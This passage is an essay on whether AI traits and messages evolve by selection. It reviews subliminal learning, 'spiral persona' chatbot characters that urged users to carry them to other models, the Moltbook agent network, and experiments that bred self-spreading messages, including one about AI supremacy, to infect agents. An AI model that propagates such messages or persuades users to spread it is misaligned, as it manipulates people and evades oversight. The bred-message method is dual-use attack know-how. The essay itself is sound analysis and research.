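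This copying is inexact. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often acquire traits related to the teacher's trait as well as the trait itself, which adds some variation. These experiments demonstrate hidden heredity, which selection could act on, but they don't demonstrate selection, because nothing in them caused owl-loving models to be copied more often than others.

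### Text that spreads between chatbots and agents

Text is by far the fastest of these channels. In the two days Hintze needed to teach one child, a message that agents passed on every five minutes would go through 576 generations. Text also spreads between models that share no weights or training.

In September 2025, Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* described chatbot characters that seemed to spread themselves. Many talked about spirals, so she called them "spiral personas". Their users posted prompts that could bring out similar characters in other people's chatbots. Nearly all the characters started in some version of ChatGPT, but users often carried them to other models, frequently at the chatbot's suggestion. According to *Parasitic AI*, CivAI's summary of the reports, the characters began projects with their users in about 30% of cases. Some projects preserved a description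 of the character so that it could reappear later.

These cases are good evidence of copying, much of it done by people, but they do not show that inherited differences made some versions spread more than others. Similar characters could also appear in many places because the same model tends to produce them, even if none descends from another. *Persona Parasitology* observes that writers had mostly used the idea of parasites to describe the phenomenon, and asks what the idea would predict.

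Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents, provided a much larger population in early 2026. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports more than two million registered agents. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found that many posts followed templates or duplicated one another, and that agents responded quickly but seldom held long exchanges. Some themes did spread widely, including a mock religion called Crustafarianism, but *Let There Be Claws* (2026) notes that researchers cannot use public records to separate the agents' own behaviour from what their owners told them to post.

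Laboratory experiments can follow each step of this copying. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied messages that lead an agent to adopt an idea and pass it on. The researchers bred these messages by having a language model rewrite candidates and keeping those that spread best. Harmful ideas spread less readily than harmless ones, and a short warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted a message about AI supremacy that spread among agents running on some other models.

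In one set of tests, pairs of agents met briefly and then forgot the conversation, except for what they had saved in files. Some messages survived ten such steps. If each meeting passes a message on with probability p, the message tends to multiply when each carrier meets more than 1/p other agents. If one meeting in six succeeds, each carrier would have to meet more than six others.

The content often changed as messages were copied. A message about AI rights turned into a general promise to take other minds seriously, and a message about American dominance turned into one about the software the agents ran on. In some chains the original idea faded while the message kept spreading as well as before. As in Hintze's lineages, the messages kept their ability to be copied for longer than they kept content that copying did not depend on.

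Blind selection could have occurred in these chains, because a version that convinced more agents left more descendants. But Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute the changes to how agents rewrote the message. Agents mixed it with their existing instructions and tended to make it more acceptable to themselves when they paraphrased it. This biased mutation can push every lineage in the same direction even if all versions spread equally well.

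*Interactive Alignment* (2026) finds clear evidence in incident reports from outside the laboratory that agents passed ideas and methods to one another, but no sign that they made full copies of themselves. It describes this as a strong case for cultural evolution. The reports support inheritance, but a neutral control like the one in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* would be needed to distinguish selection from biased rewriting.
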